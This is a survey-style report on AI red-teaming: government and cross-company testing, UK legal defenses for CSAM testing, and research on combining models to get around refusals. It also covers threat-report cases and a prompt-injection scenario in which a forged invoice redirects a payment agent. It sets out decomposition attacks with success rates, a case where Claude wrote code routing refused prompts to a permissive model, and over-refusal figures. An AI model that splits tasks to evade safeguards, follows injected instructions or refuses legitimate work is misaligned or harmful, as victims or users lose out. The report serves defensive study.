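The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent as a product in July 2025. It found two new software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

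CAISI had expertise in both software and jailbreaks, and it could attack the whole product. Software specialists alone might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities, and a team that only wrote jailbreaks might not have found them.

#### Which companies take part, and what is in scope

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These three companies signed on May 5, 2026, and may hand over models with weakened or missing safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The government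 can test models before and after release.

Microsoft also signed with the British institute. Microsoft's account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, emphasizes national security and large-scale threats to public safety. The British agreement also covers research on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. Microsoft mentions testing in several modalities only when describing a separate project, in which the nonprofit MLCommons is expanding its AILuminate benchmarks with institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore.

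OpenAI's account of its work with the two institutes doesn't mention images, speech or video either, probably because of the focus on national security. A model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon mostly through text and code, while fake nudes and cloned voices usually harm one person at a time. So the testers with the best access are working on different harms from the ones generated images and voices most often cause.

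In August 2026, the US government finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models. The tests cover hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not released the framework as of September.

#### Who sees the government's results

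Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the US center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

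Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the center's findings. Others think that being close to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded center could run more tests without publishing the results. The companies would then benefit from the findings, but customers, researchers and foreign regulators would not.

### Companies testing one another's models

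In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly available models using tests they had built for their own. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company loosened some of its models' safeguards for the tests. Both published their findings that August.

A competitor knows how to build these systems and has no reason to overlook a rival's flaws. It also uses different tests, which helps because a developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions on some tests of factual accuracy, apparently because of uncertainty about the answers. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o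 and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

A company testing a competitor's models also has reasons to publish results that make its own models look better. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing at the same time and discussing the limits of their methods, but no neutral party ran the tests.

The exercise consisted of text conversations and simulated tasks, some with tools. GPT-4o could already handle images and speech, but the companies didn't test those abilities. They tested models rather than finished products.

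Such arrangements depend on goodwill. Shortly before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while promising continued access for safety evaluations. Microsoft describes looser cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group in which developers work on shared testing methods. Shared methods make tests easier to compare, but they don't involve companies testing each other's models.

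### What testing beyond text requires

A red team that is good at attacking chatbots may lack the people to test speech and pictures. Testing a voice system requires speakers of many languages, and of each language's accents. Even the GPT-4o exercise, with about 100 testers and 45 languages, would have had just over two people per language if each covered one. Two testers from Lisbon could find many problems in Portuguese without learning how the model handles a teenager from Recife or an 80-year-old from rural Angola.

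Written tests are easier to expand because a company can translate its prompts by machine. Testing speech requires people who can hear when a reply sounds mocking or when the model has misunderstood a regional expression. Testing images also requires local knowledge, because a hand gesture or a flag can be harmless in one country and a threat in another. Microsoft says it formed its alliance partly because no internal team can fully reproduce this knowledge.

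Testing generated pictures and recordings also requires media forensics, the study of whether a recording is genuine and how someone altered it. A forensic specialist can help determine whether a fake would fool an ordinary person and whether an expert could later prove that it was fake. A cloned voice might fool a grandmother who gets a phone call asking for money, even if an expert could later prove to a court that the voice was fake.

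Testing for child safety requires people who know how offenders behave. They may recognize coded words or the early stages of grooming in a conversation that seems friendly to anyone else. They also need to know the law, because the category of an image can determine which offense applies. British law has separate offenses for clearly artificial and photorealistic images, and Daniel Jackson, a lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, points out that AI images increasingly fall between the two.

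#### Protecting the testers

Testers can skim a violent paragraph, but to grade a violent video they often have to watch it to the end with the sound on. Someone who reviews several hundred such clips a week may suffer psychologically. A company can blur pictures or show them in gray, limit daily hours, provide counseling, let testers refuse a subject without giving a reason, and have an automated grader sort the obvious cases first.

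Some of these measures make the testing worse. Blurring can hide a small symbol that makes a picture dangerous, and muting a clip prevents testers from noticing harmful audio. If an automated grader sorts the clips first, people will miss its mistakes unless they check a sample of what it rejected. Companies that report their red-teaming rarely explain how they handle this trade-off.

### Material that nobody may create

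Testers normally check a filter by producing the forbidden material and counting how much gets through. In many countries they can't do this for child sexual abuse images, because creating or possessing one is a crime whatever the purpose. The UK's ban on indecent photographs of children has covered realistic synthetic images since a 1994 amendment added "pseudo-photographs".

ChatGPT applies two checks to image requests, one to the prompt and one to the finished picture. A company can test the prompt check by disconnecting the image generator and counting how many bad prompts the check refuses. But testing the picture check requires pictures, like the thousands that OpenAI generated to test Images 2.0. OpenAI can't lawfully generate child abuse images for this test in a country that bans making them, so it can't directly measure the generator's failure rate or the combined strength of the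 two checks for that material.

Most companies have instead used methods that UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes as indirect and imperfect. For example, a developer could test whether a model will draw nude adults and whether it will draw ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but the test can't show how often it would or whether the filters would stop the result.

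Criminals don't have this limitation. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up 26,385% from the year before, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). That works out to only 13 videos in 2024, so the filters on video generators have become important very quickly.

### The UK's authorized testers

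In November 2025, the UK government proposed a solution to the legal barriers to testing AI for abuse images, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law blocked companies from doing this testing or exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

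Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now address the legal risk to testers. Section 111 lets a government minister make regulations that give authorized people a defense if they commit certain offenses while testing a technology. The tests must aim to find out whether the technology was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so.

Section 112 lists the offenses, which cover indecent photographs of children, extreme pornography, sharing or creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing written advice on abusing children. Including written advice means authorized testers could check whether a text chatbot teaches grooming. The government widened an earlier proposal, which dealt only with child abuse images, to include these other harms (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The defense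 is meant to apply throughout the UK.

Authorization can come with conditions, and the minister can suspend or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the government's costs, and could face a criminal fine if they break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The AI Security Institute expects only a small number of organizations to qualify, and is helping to design rules that keep illegal images from leaking and protect researchers' well-being.

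Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only allow the minister to create the defense through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have made any. More than a year after the announcement, British testers seem to have no more protection than before.

The Act also creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to make child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offense is not yet in force either. Once it is, testers who download such a generator to study it could need the new defense, although the offense has exceptions for crime prevention, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom.

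The system will leave gaps even when it is running. The defense covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, but it is less clear whether it would cover tests of a stand-alone detector, which only recognizes such images. The defense also won't protect testers in other countries, so an international company might have to do this work in Britain and would need to be careful about sending the images abroad.

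Testing before release also can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and removing its protections. The institute says this itself, and has published a protocol with the child safety organization Thorn that also covers websites that host models. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

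### Independent researchers

People with no special arrangement with the company found many of the failures that became public, as Mindgard did with ChatGPT's images and the Reuters reporters did with Grok. Such outsiders can publish without asking the company first, but they risk losing their accounts and, in some cases, being sued or prosecuted.

An account ban can end a red-teaming project. The British institute triggered large numbers of warnings while searching for jailbreaks, and it could continue only because OpenAI had switched off the bans. An academic doing the same work from an ordinary account would probably lose the account partway through and have fewer attempts to report. Opening new accounts may break the company's terms of service.

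*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper led by Shayne Longpre, proposes that AI companies make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects those people from account suspension. The technical one is harder to provide because a company has to distinguish researchers from criminals who send the same prompts. To help with this, universities or another trusted body could vet the researchers, although this could exclude people without the right connections.

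A company's promise binds only that company, so it can't stop a prosecutor, or a person whose photograph a tester used, from taking action. If a test involves products from several companies, permission from one doesn't cover the others.

In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges against people doing good-faith security research. The policy helps someone who looks for a way to steal data from an assistant, but it may not help someone who tests whether a voice model will imitate a senator, because it concerns security flaws and a harmful output may not count as one.

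Researchers can avoid some of these risks by choosing their material carefully. The Reuters reporters used their own photographs to test Grok's response to real faces without humiliating a stranger. That approach doesn't work for child abuse images, because nobody can consent to those on a child's behalf. In Britain, independent researchers will need government authorization to test whether AI systems produce such images, and the government has so far named only developers and child protection charities as likely candidates.

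## Misuse that combines models from different companies

Most of the testing described so far examines one company's model or product at a time, but a wrongdoer can open accounts with several companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that this makes misuse possible even if every model passes its own tests. Many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model will do the difficult part because it has no reason to refuse, and a weaker model that refuses less often can do the rest.

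Suppose someone wants to slip a program with a hidden security hole into a shared software project. A strong commercial model refuses to write it, and a weak model writes one that doesn't work. But the strong model will write the same program without the hole, since that is an ordinary programming request, and the weak model can then add the hole.

In this kind of misuse, someone splits a harmful task into parts and gives them to different models. Unlike a jailbreak, this doesn't bypass any safeguard. The strong model does what its developer intended, so a red team that tests it alone finds nothing to report, and the developer has no failed refusal to fix.

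### The threat model

Jones and colleagues describe the attack as a game played in rounds. The attacker has a set of models, *M*. Each model *m* in the set turns a prompt *x* into an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* decides whether an output achieves the attacker's goal, with *r*(*o*) = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. By round *n*, the attacker has a transcript of everything so far:

τ = {(*m*₁, *x*₁, *o*₁), …, (*m*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ₋₁, *o*ₙ₋₁)}

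The attacker *a* is a rule that uses the models, the transcript and the test to choose the next prompt and the model that gets it:

*a*(*M*, τ, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ)

The attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 and loses after *N* unsuccessful rounds. In the example, the strong model's program scores 0 in round one because it has no security vulnerability, and the weak model's edited version scores 1 in round two.

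If *M* contains only one model, this is the ordinary test of a single model. Adding models can't make the attacker worse off, since the attacker can always ignore them, and it helps when the models are good at different things.

The definition must also limit the attacker's own skill. Otherwise, someone who could write the harmful program themselves could ask any model to copy it out, and this would count as a successful attack using that model alone. The researchers therefore consider attackers who must choose a strategy in advance and run it automatically, and tasks too hard for any person. Their experiments mostly cover automated attacks.

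### The experiments and their baselines

The code experiment used 100 programming questions, each with three possible security holes, for 300 tasks. The strong models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The weak ones were five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. GPT-4 judged whether each program both worked and contained the hole.

The researchers ran two single-model baselines. In one, they asked a model to do the whole job at once. In the other, the same model did both steps, first writing a safe program and then adding the vulnerability. They needed the second baseline to tell whether an improvement came from using two models or only from splitting the job.

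| Weak model | Alone, whole job | Alone, two steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

Opus alone scored 0% on both baselines because it refused nearly every request. Llama 2 70B alone scored at most 3.3%, but the two models together succeeded on 42.7% of the tasks.

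Mixtral is the exception, doing no better when paired with Haiku than alone (24.3% against 25.3%). Pairing it with Opus added 6 points, but the two rates have standard errors of 2.7 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is about √(2.7² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.7 points if the samples are independent. The gain is then about 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. A partner is less useful to a model that is already fairly capable and rarely refuses.

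The image experiment paired OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open image generator, to make pictures containing nudity. DALL-E 3 generated a clothed scene, and Stable Diffusion edited it. OpenAI's filters on finished images would not have prevented this, because DALL-E 3's image was harmless. The researchers labeled the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each picture was made. On 100 unrealistic scenes, such as lunch in space, the pair succeeded 30% of the time, and neither model alone did better than 2%. On 100 yoga scenes, the pair succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 12% for Stable Diffusion working in two steps. On everyday activities, the rates were 14% and 4%.

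Some jobs are hard for a person to split, so in another experiment the weak model split them. Given a request for a hacking script, it made up three related but harmless tasks. The strong model solved those, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original request. The best pair, Mixtral and Opus, produced working scripts for 21.5% of 130 tasks, compared with 10.8% for the best single model.

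The task in the last experiment was to write tweets that would turn particular users against a politician. Pairing Mistral 7B with Opus improved results by 5% when the tweets had to work on one user and by 33% when they had to work on two. This is the weakest evidence in the paper because the tweets were not tested on real people. GPT-4 played the users, basing them on tweets from accounts in a Russian disinformation campaign.

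GPT-4 was also the only grader of the code, because having security experts check all 12,000 programs would have cost too much. Automated graders make many mistakes. Equal leniency in every case couldn't explain the difference between 3% and 43%, but the true rates may be quite different from those reported. Opus also wrote the programming questions and hacking tasks before it was tested as the strongest model, so the problems may have suited it.

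More importantly, the researchers made little effort to jailbreak the strong models, and they say better jailbreaks might beat combinations on some of the tasks. The experiments therefore compare combining models with simply asking a strong model for help, which is a weak baseline.

### Harder questions and stronger refusals

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) compares split requests with serious jailbreaks. It introduces a new test because most existing ones can't show whether a strong model helps an attacker. Weak models that don't refuse can already do most of the tasks in standard safety benchmarks. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of a harder, widely used set of questions about dangerous knowledge without refusing, so there were almost no refusals to get around.

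A useful question has to be too hard for the weak model, refused by well-protected models, and answerable by a strong model that doesn't refuse. The researchers had a model write 4,800 candidates and filtered them down to 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. They measure what they call misuse uplift on a set of tasks *T*:

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

Here *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

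The table shows results on the 50 biology questions. Each attack could call the strong model 12 times per question. The jailbreak column shows the best of four published methods. The last column shows results for the researchers' improved way of splitting a question, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the weak partner.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
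| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting worked much better than jailbreaking against GPT-5, the most resistant model, and against o3. Against the other models, it worked about as well or slightly worse. This makes sense, because an attacker who can easily jailbreak a model has no reason to disguise the question. As companies get better at blocking jailbreaks, splitting becomes more attractive to attackers.

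GPT-5 refused almost all of the full questions but answered 48.3% of the harmless-looking pieces they were split into. When Brown and colleagues split questions that the strong model was willing to answer whole, accuracy fell, so the gain from splitting comes from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computing.

The 50.6% figure overstates the danger. Guessing on these four-option multiple-choice questions gives 25%, so GPT-5's help added roughly 25 points. With only 50 questions, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about 7 points either way. Picking the right option is also very different from doing laboratory work.

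An attacker may not need to use the strong model for each job. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous ability between the open model and an unrestricted strong model. Answers from newer models closed more of the gap.

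### Do the conditions still hold?

Combining models helps an attacker only while strong models refuse harmful tasks but will do their harmless parts, and another model will do the remaining parts but can't do the whole task alone.

Models still differ widely in how often they refuse. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test that their company, Scale AI, ran in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks, covering eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to comply. An AI grader counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. Of the six models tested, the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

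Scale, which sells red-teaming, didn't name the models in its summary, and each request in its test was a single message. The test shows that an attacker could find a model that complies, but it doesn't show what two models could do together because it didn't combine them. Oathout and colleagues conclude that an attacker refused by one model will turn to a more permissive one.

If the open model's answers to the requests behind the 44% figure were good enough to use, the attacker didn't need a second model, as with Mixtral on the vulnerable code. Better open models make combinations unnecessary for easy jobs. Combinations should matter most for jobs just beyond what the best open model can do, and those jobs change as open models improve.

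Whether strong models will do the harmless parts depends on the field. In biology, developers now block much more than openly dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, says the company restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions on its recent models, those whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons. One researcher planning risky bird flu experiments ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the others blocked the work. Chemists and vaccine researchers also ask dual-use questions and run into the same filters.

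Refusing harmless requests is much harder for companies in programming. The harmless half of the code experiment was a request for a secure program, and a company that refused such requests would lose customers. The same is true of requests for a picture of someone on a beach or a polite email to a stranger. Most documented misuse also happens in these fields.

### Real operations

Developers' reports on the accounts they ban show that people combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) listed the use of multiple models as a trend. A covert influence operation that probably came from Russia used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' generators. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing emails and asked it how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also recognized one of its banned operators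 in a report by Anthropic.

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described attackers as planning with ChatGPT and then carrying out their schemes with other models. But OpenAI could not confirm that the phishing group had gone ahead with the automation, or which model it would have used.

OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. CyberScoop describes the main example, an operator linked to Chinese law enforcement who uploaded status reports to ChatGPT. The reports mentioned Chinese models running on the computers of the operator's group, which probably used one of them to prepare a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister.

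Anthropic's September report has the most detail. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and several of the operations gave Claude one job and other tools another:

| Operation | What Claude did | What other tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive dating apps | Chatted with users as thousands of invented people | One model suggested replies to paid workers and screened photos and voices, and another made profile pictures |
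| Service for virologists | Answered ordinary prompts and wrote much of the service's code | A competitor's model answered prompts that Claude would refuse |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Probably drew the pictures, then turned the stories into audio and video |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Designed and wrote the software | Models on local computers wrote the files on individuals |

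The dating apps come closest to the pattern in the Jones paper. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 of them and advertised that users would meet real people. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages. The instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary companion role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A company that tested Claude's replies one at a time would have found a chatbot playing a character and might have missed the fraud.

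The virology service worked differently because it didn't disguise anything. Its developer had built a switch that sent sensitive prompts to a more permissive model, and a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code after the developer presented it as a fix for over-refusal. How strictly Claude refused made little difference to the service's customers, since they got whatever the most permissive available model would give them. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm.

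The Mali case shows how little a company can do once a system no longer depends on its model. Anthropic banned the consultant who had used Claude to build the system, which was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, but the system kept running because it used models on the customer's own computers.

#### Scripts, voices and video

A fraudster can also combine different companies' models, using one to write a script, another to clone a voice and a third to make a video. Each output can look harmless by itself. A script in which a son says he has lost his phone could be for a film, and a cloned voice reading a shopping list breaks no rule if the voice's owner agreed to the cloning.

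Microsoft's red team built the first two steps of such a fraud by connecting a jailbroken model to speech programs. The dating apps combined text, pictures and video in a real fraud. Claude could not make live video calls, so the studio paid real people to make them, about one for every three AI personas. When nobody was available, the apps showed recorded clips as if they were live. A convincing live video generator could replace the people making the calls.

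Influence operations have made greater use of synthetic media. The Bangladeshi operator used a program that prompted Claude for fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. The material then became audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Since Claude couldn't make images, Anthropic assumes the image prompts went to another company's model. In Iran, one operator used Claude to help run a propaganda workshop that cloned the voices of three writers. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group gave AI-generated avatars Persian voices and presented them as ordinary Iranians.

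These reports show that people combine models, but not how often. Each company sees only what passes through its own service and has to guess at the rest, as Anthropic did with the Bangladeshi pictures. Nobody sees a model running on the attacker's own computer. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are notable, not typical.

### How much does the combination add?

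Skilled attackers have little need to combine models, since a good programmer can already hide a vulnerability in a program and a professional forger can edit a photograph. The threat model applies only to attackers who have limited skill or want to automate the work. There are many attackers of both kinds. Anthropic's cases include a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organizations and someone who knew no Arabic but ran a recruitment campaign in Syrian dialect.

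People can also combine ordinary tools for misuse. A fraudster could always write a script, hire an actor and edit a film, and Brown and colleagues point out that someone with a search engine and an open model can already do most of the tasks in standard safety benchmarks. This is a fair objection to the Jones experiments, which didn't compare the pairs of models with a weak model plus a search engine or a photo editor. It is less convincing for the harder biology questions, which the researchers chose because the weak models failed on them, though a good search might still have turned up some of the answers.

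The remaining objection is that the added risk is small. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. OpenAI's full February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes AI-generated posts from the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, so their success depended on something other than the AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT for both comments and cartoons. Most of their posts got little or no response.

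AI can also add harm without giving attackers new abilities. None of the hacking groups in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique, but AI did work that used to need a team, which makes more victims worth attacking. The dating fraud didn't use a clever trick either, and it reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

The cases include no comparison between an operation that used several models and a similar one that used only one. The dating studio might have done just as well with a single company's text and image models. Threat reports therefore provide evidence that people combine models, but the evidence that combinations do more than single models comes from laboratory tests.

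#### Whose risk is it?

Many researchers think developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do. With several models in play, the answer depends on which models came first. Let *R*(*M*) be the highest success rate an attacker can reach with the set of models *M*. The marginal risk of a new model *s* is then

*R*(*M* ∪ {*s*}) − *R*(*M*)

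In the vulnerable-code results, the marginal risk of Claude 3 Opus varies with the models an attacker already has. The table gives this risk for attackers with different models, counting only the combinations that Jones and colleagues tested.

| Models the attacker already has | Best rate before | Best rate with Opus | Added by Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
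| Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Haiku | 42.0% | 49.7% | 7.7 points |

The same model adds 39, 25 or 8 points to the attacker's best rate, depending on which models were already available. Each company that releases a model late can truthfully say that it adds little, even as that rate climbs from about 3% to about 50%. Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether a particular release makes things worse, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility for the total.

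A company may still be justified in releasing a model that adds a large marginal risk. In this experiment, Opus contributed the ability to write good, secure code, which is also very useful to legitimate users. Jones and colleagues accept that the benefits of such an ability may outweigh the harm.

### What a test across companies would need

A fair test would compare the pair with every simpler attack, giving each the same number of tries:

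- each model alone, asked for the whole job,
- each model alone, with the job split into steps,
- each model alone, with the best known jailbreak,
- the weak model plus ordinary tools such as web search,
- the two models together.

The combination adds something only if the last of these beats the rest. The Jones experiments left out jailbreaks and ordinary tools, while the biology test included jailbreaks. A tester who tries many pairs should also rerun the best one on new tasks, because the highest of 15 results is partly luck.

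The grader has to judge the finished product, because every step before the last may be harmless. For code, testers can run the program in a closed environment and see whether the attack works. For a scam that combines a script, a voice and a video, people would have to judge the whole result, since three automated graders could each approve their part. Oathout and colleagues already grade combined output within a single conversation, counting three partial answers that add up to a working tool the same as handing over the tool, but when the answers come from different companies' models, nobody has the whole conversation to grade.

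Testers also need to know which model produced each answer. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly sending almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude over ten days and presenting Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If the accusation is true, a tester who paired Claude with Kimi during those days could have been pairing Claude with itself.

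Testers would also need permission from every company involved. Government institutes already have access to several developers' models, but a test of dating fraud or cloned voices would be outside their usual work.

#### Catching the pieces

A red team should also check whether anyone would notice the attack. Brown and colleagues tested detectors using AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safety filter scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

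Looking at a user's history helped more. The researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model judge them together, which raised its score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in large numbers of harmless questions. In practice, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building spying tools, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the group spread the work over small sessions.

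This kind of detector works only if all the requests come from one account at one company. An attacker who uses two companies leaves each with only half the history, and if the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, no company has a record of the openly harmful half. Companies could pool their records, but that would mean sharing the private conversations of millions of innocent users. For now they exchange findings about particular operations. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya, and Anthropic told other labs how the dating studio was using their models. This works after one company has found something suspicious, but not when the requests to each company look innocent.

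#### Counting the pairs

Each new model can be paired with every existing one. A set of *n* models makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 models make 190 pairs and a 21st adds 20 more. At 300 tasks per pair, as in the code experiment, those 20 new pairs produce 6,000 outputs to grade. The 21st model also adds 190 groups of three, which matter for frauds that need a script, a voice and a picture.

Testers can skip most pairs, because an attacker gains little from combining two models that both refuse or two that are equally weak. With 5 strong models and 10 permissive ones, 50 pairs are worth testing. A new strong model adds 10 pairs, and a new permissive one adds 5.

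The number of permissive models keeps growing. Although a company can retire a closed model, nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A developer's test of an unchanged model can therefore go out of date when another company publishes a new one. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is available.

Testers could do less work by keeping a small panel of the most capable permissive models, testing every new strong model in combination with them, and replacing a panel model when a better one appears. The panel would need a voice cloner and an image editor as well as language models. Otherwise it would miss frauds like the dating apps, in which other companies' models supplied faces and sorted photographs while Claude generated the conversation.

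## Testing connected agents and tools that no single company controls

Fraudsters deliberately combine different companies' models, but ordinary users create similar combinations whenever they connect an assistant to their email, files and bank. The assistant may use one company's model, call a second company's tools and read data held by a third. Usually nobody has tested that particular combination, and it can fail even if nobody involved intends harm.

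Two standards make these connections easy. Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives assistants a common way to find and use tools on other companies' servers. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when to use it. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets one company's agent pass tasks to another's. Both standards specify how to send messages, but they can't guarantee that the contents are truthful.

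### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a florist uses an assistant to pay her suppliers. An invoice arrives as a photo in a messaging app.

1. The assistant sends the photo to another company's model, along with the florist's instructions and a list of connected tools.
2. The model reads the photo and asks an accounting service for the supplier's record.
3. The accounting service returns the record, including the supplier's bank details.
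4. The model requests a payment, and the bank makes it.
5. The assistant tells the florist that it has paid the invoice.

Now suppose the photo is a forgery, with small print telling the assistant to change the supplier's bank details before paying. If the model follows this prompt injection, the accounting service receives a valid request to update a record. The bank then receives a valid order to pay an account listed in the florist's books. The florist sees a message saying that the assistant has paid the invoice.

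A voice message could work the same way. A quiet second voice could give the instruction, and the transcript may not show that the speaker changed.

| | Can see and log | Can change | Can test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging service | The photo and its sender | Its own filters | Whether its filters catch forged photos |
| Assistant's maker | The photo, the tool requests and the replies | The instructions, the tools on offer, which actions need approval | The assistant with imitation tools |
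| Model developer | Whatever the assistant sends to the model, and the model's answers | The model and its filters | The model with invented invoices |
| Accounting service | Requests to read or change records | Its access rules and tool descriptions | Its own tool |
| Bank | The payment order | Payment limits and checks | Its own payment system |
| Florist | The final message, and perhaps a long log | The permissions she grants | Very little |

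The assistant's maker can see more of the chain than anyone else, but it can't inspect the accounting service or the bank. Tests with simulated tools show only how the assistant behaves when the real tools work as expected.

### Why tests of the parts don't add up

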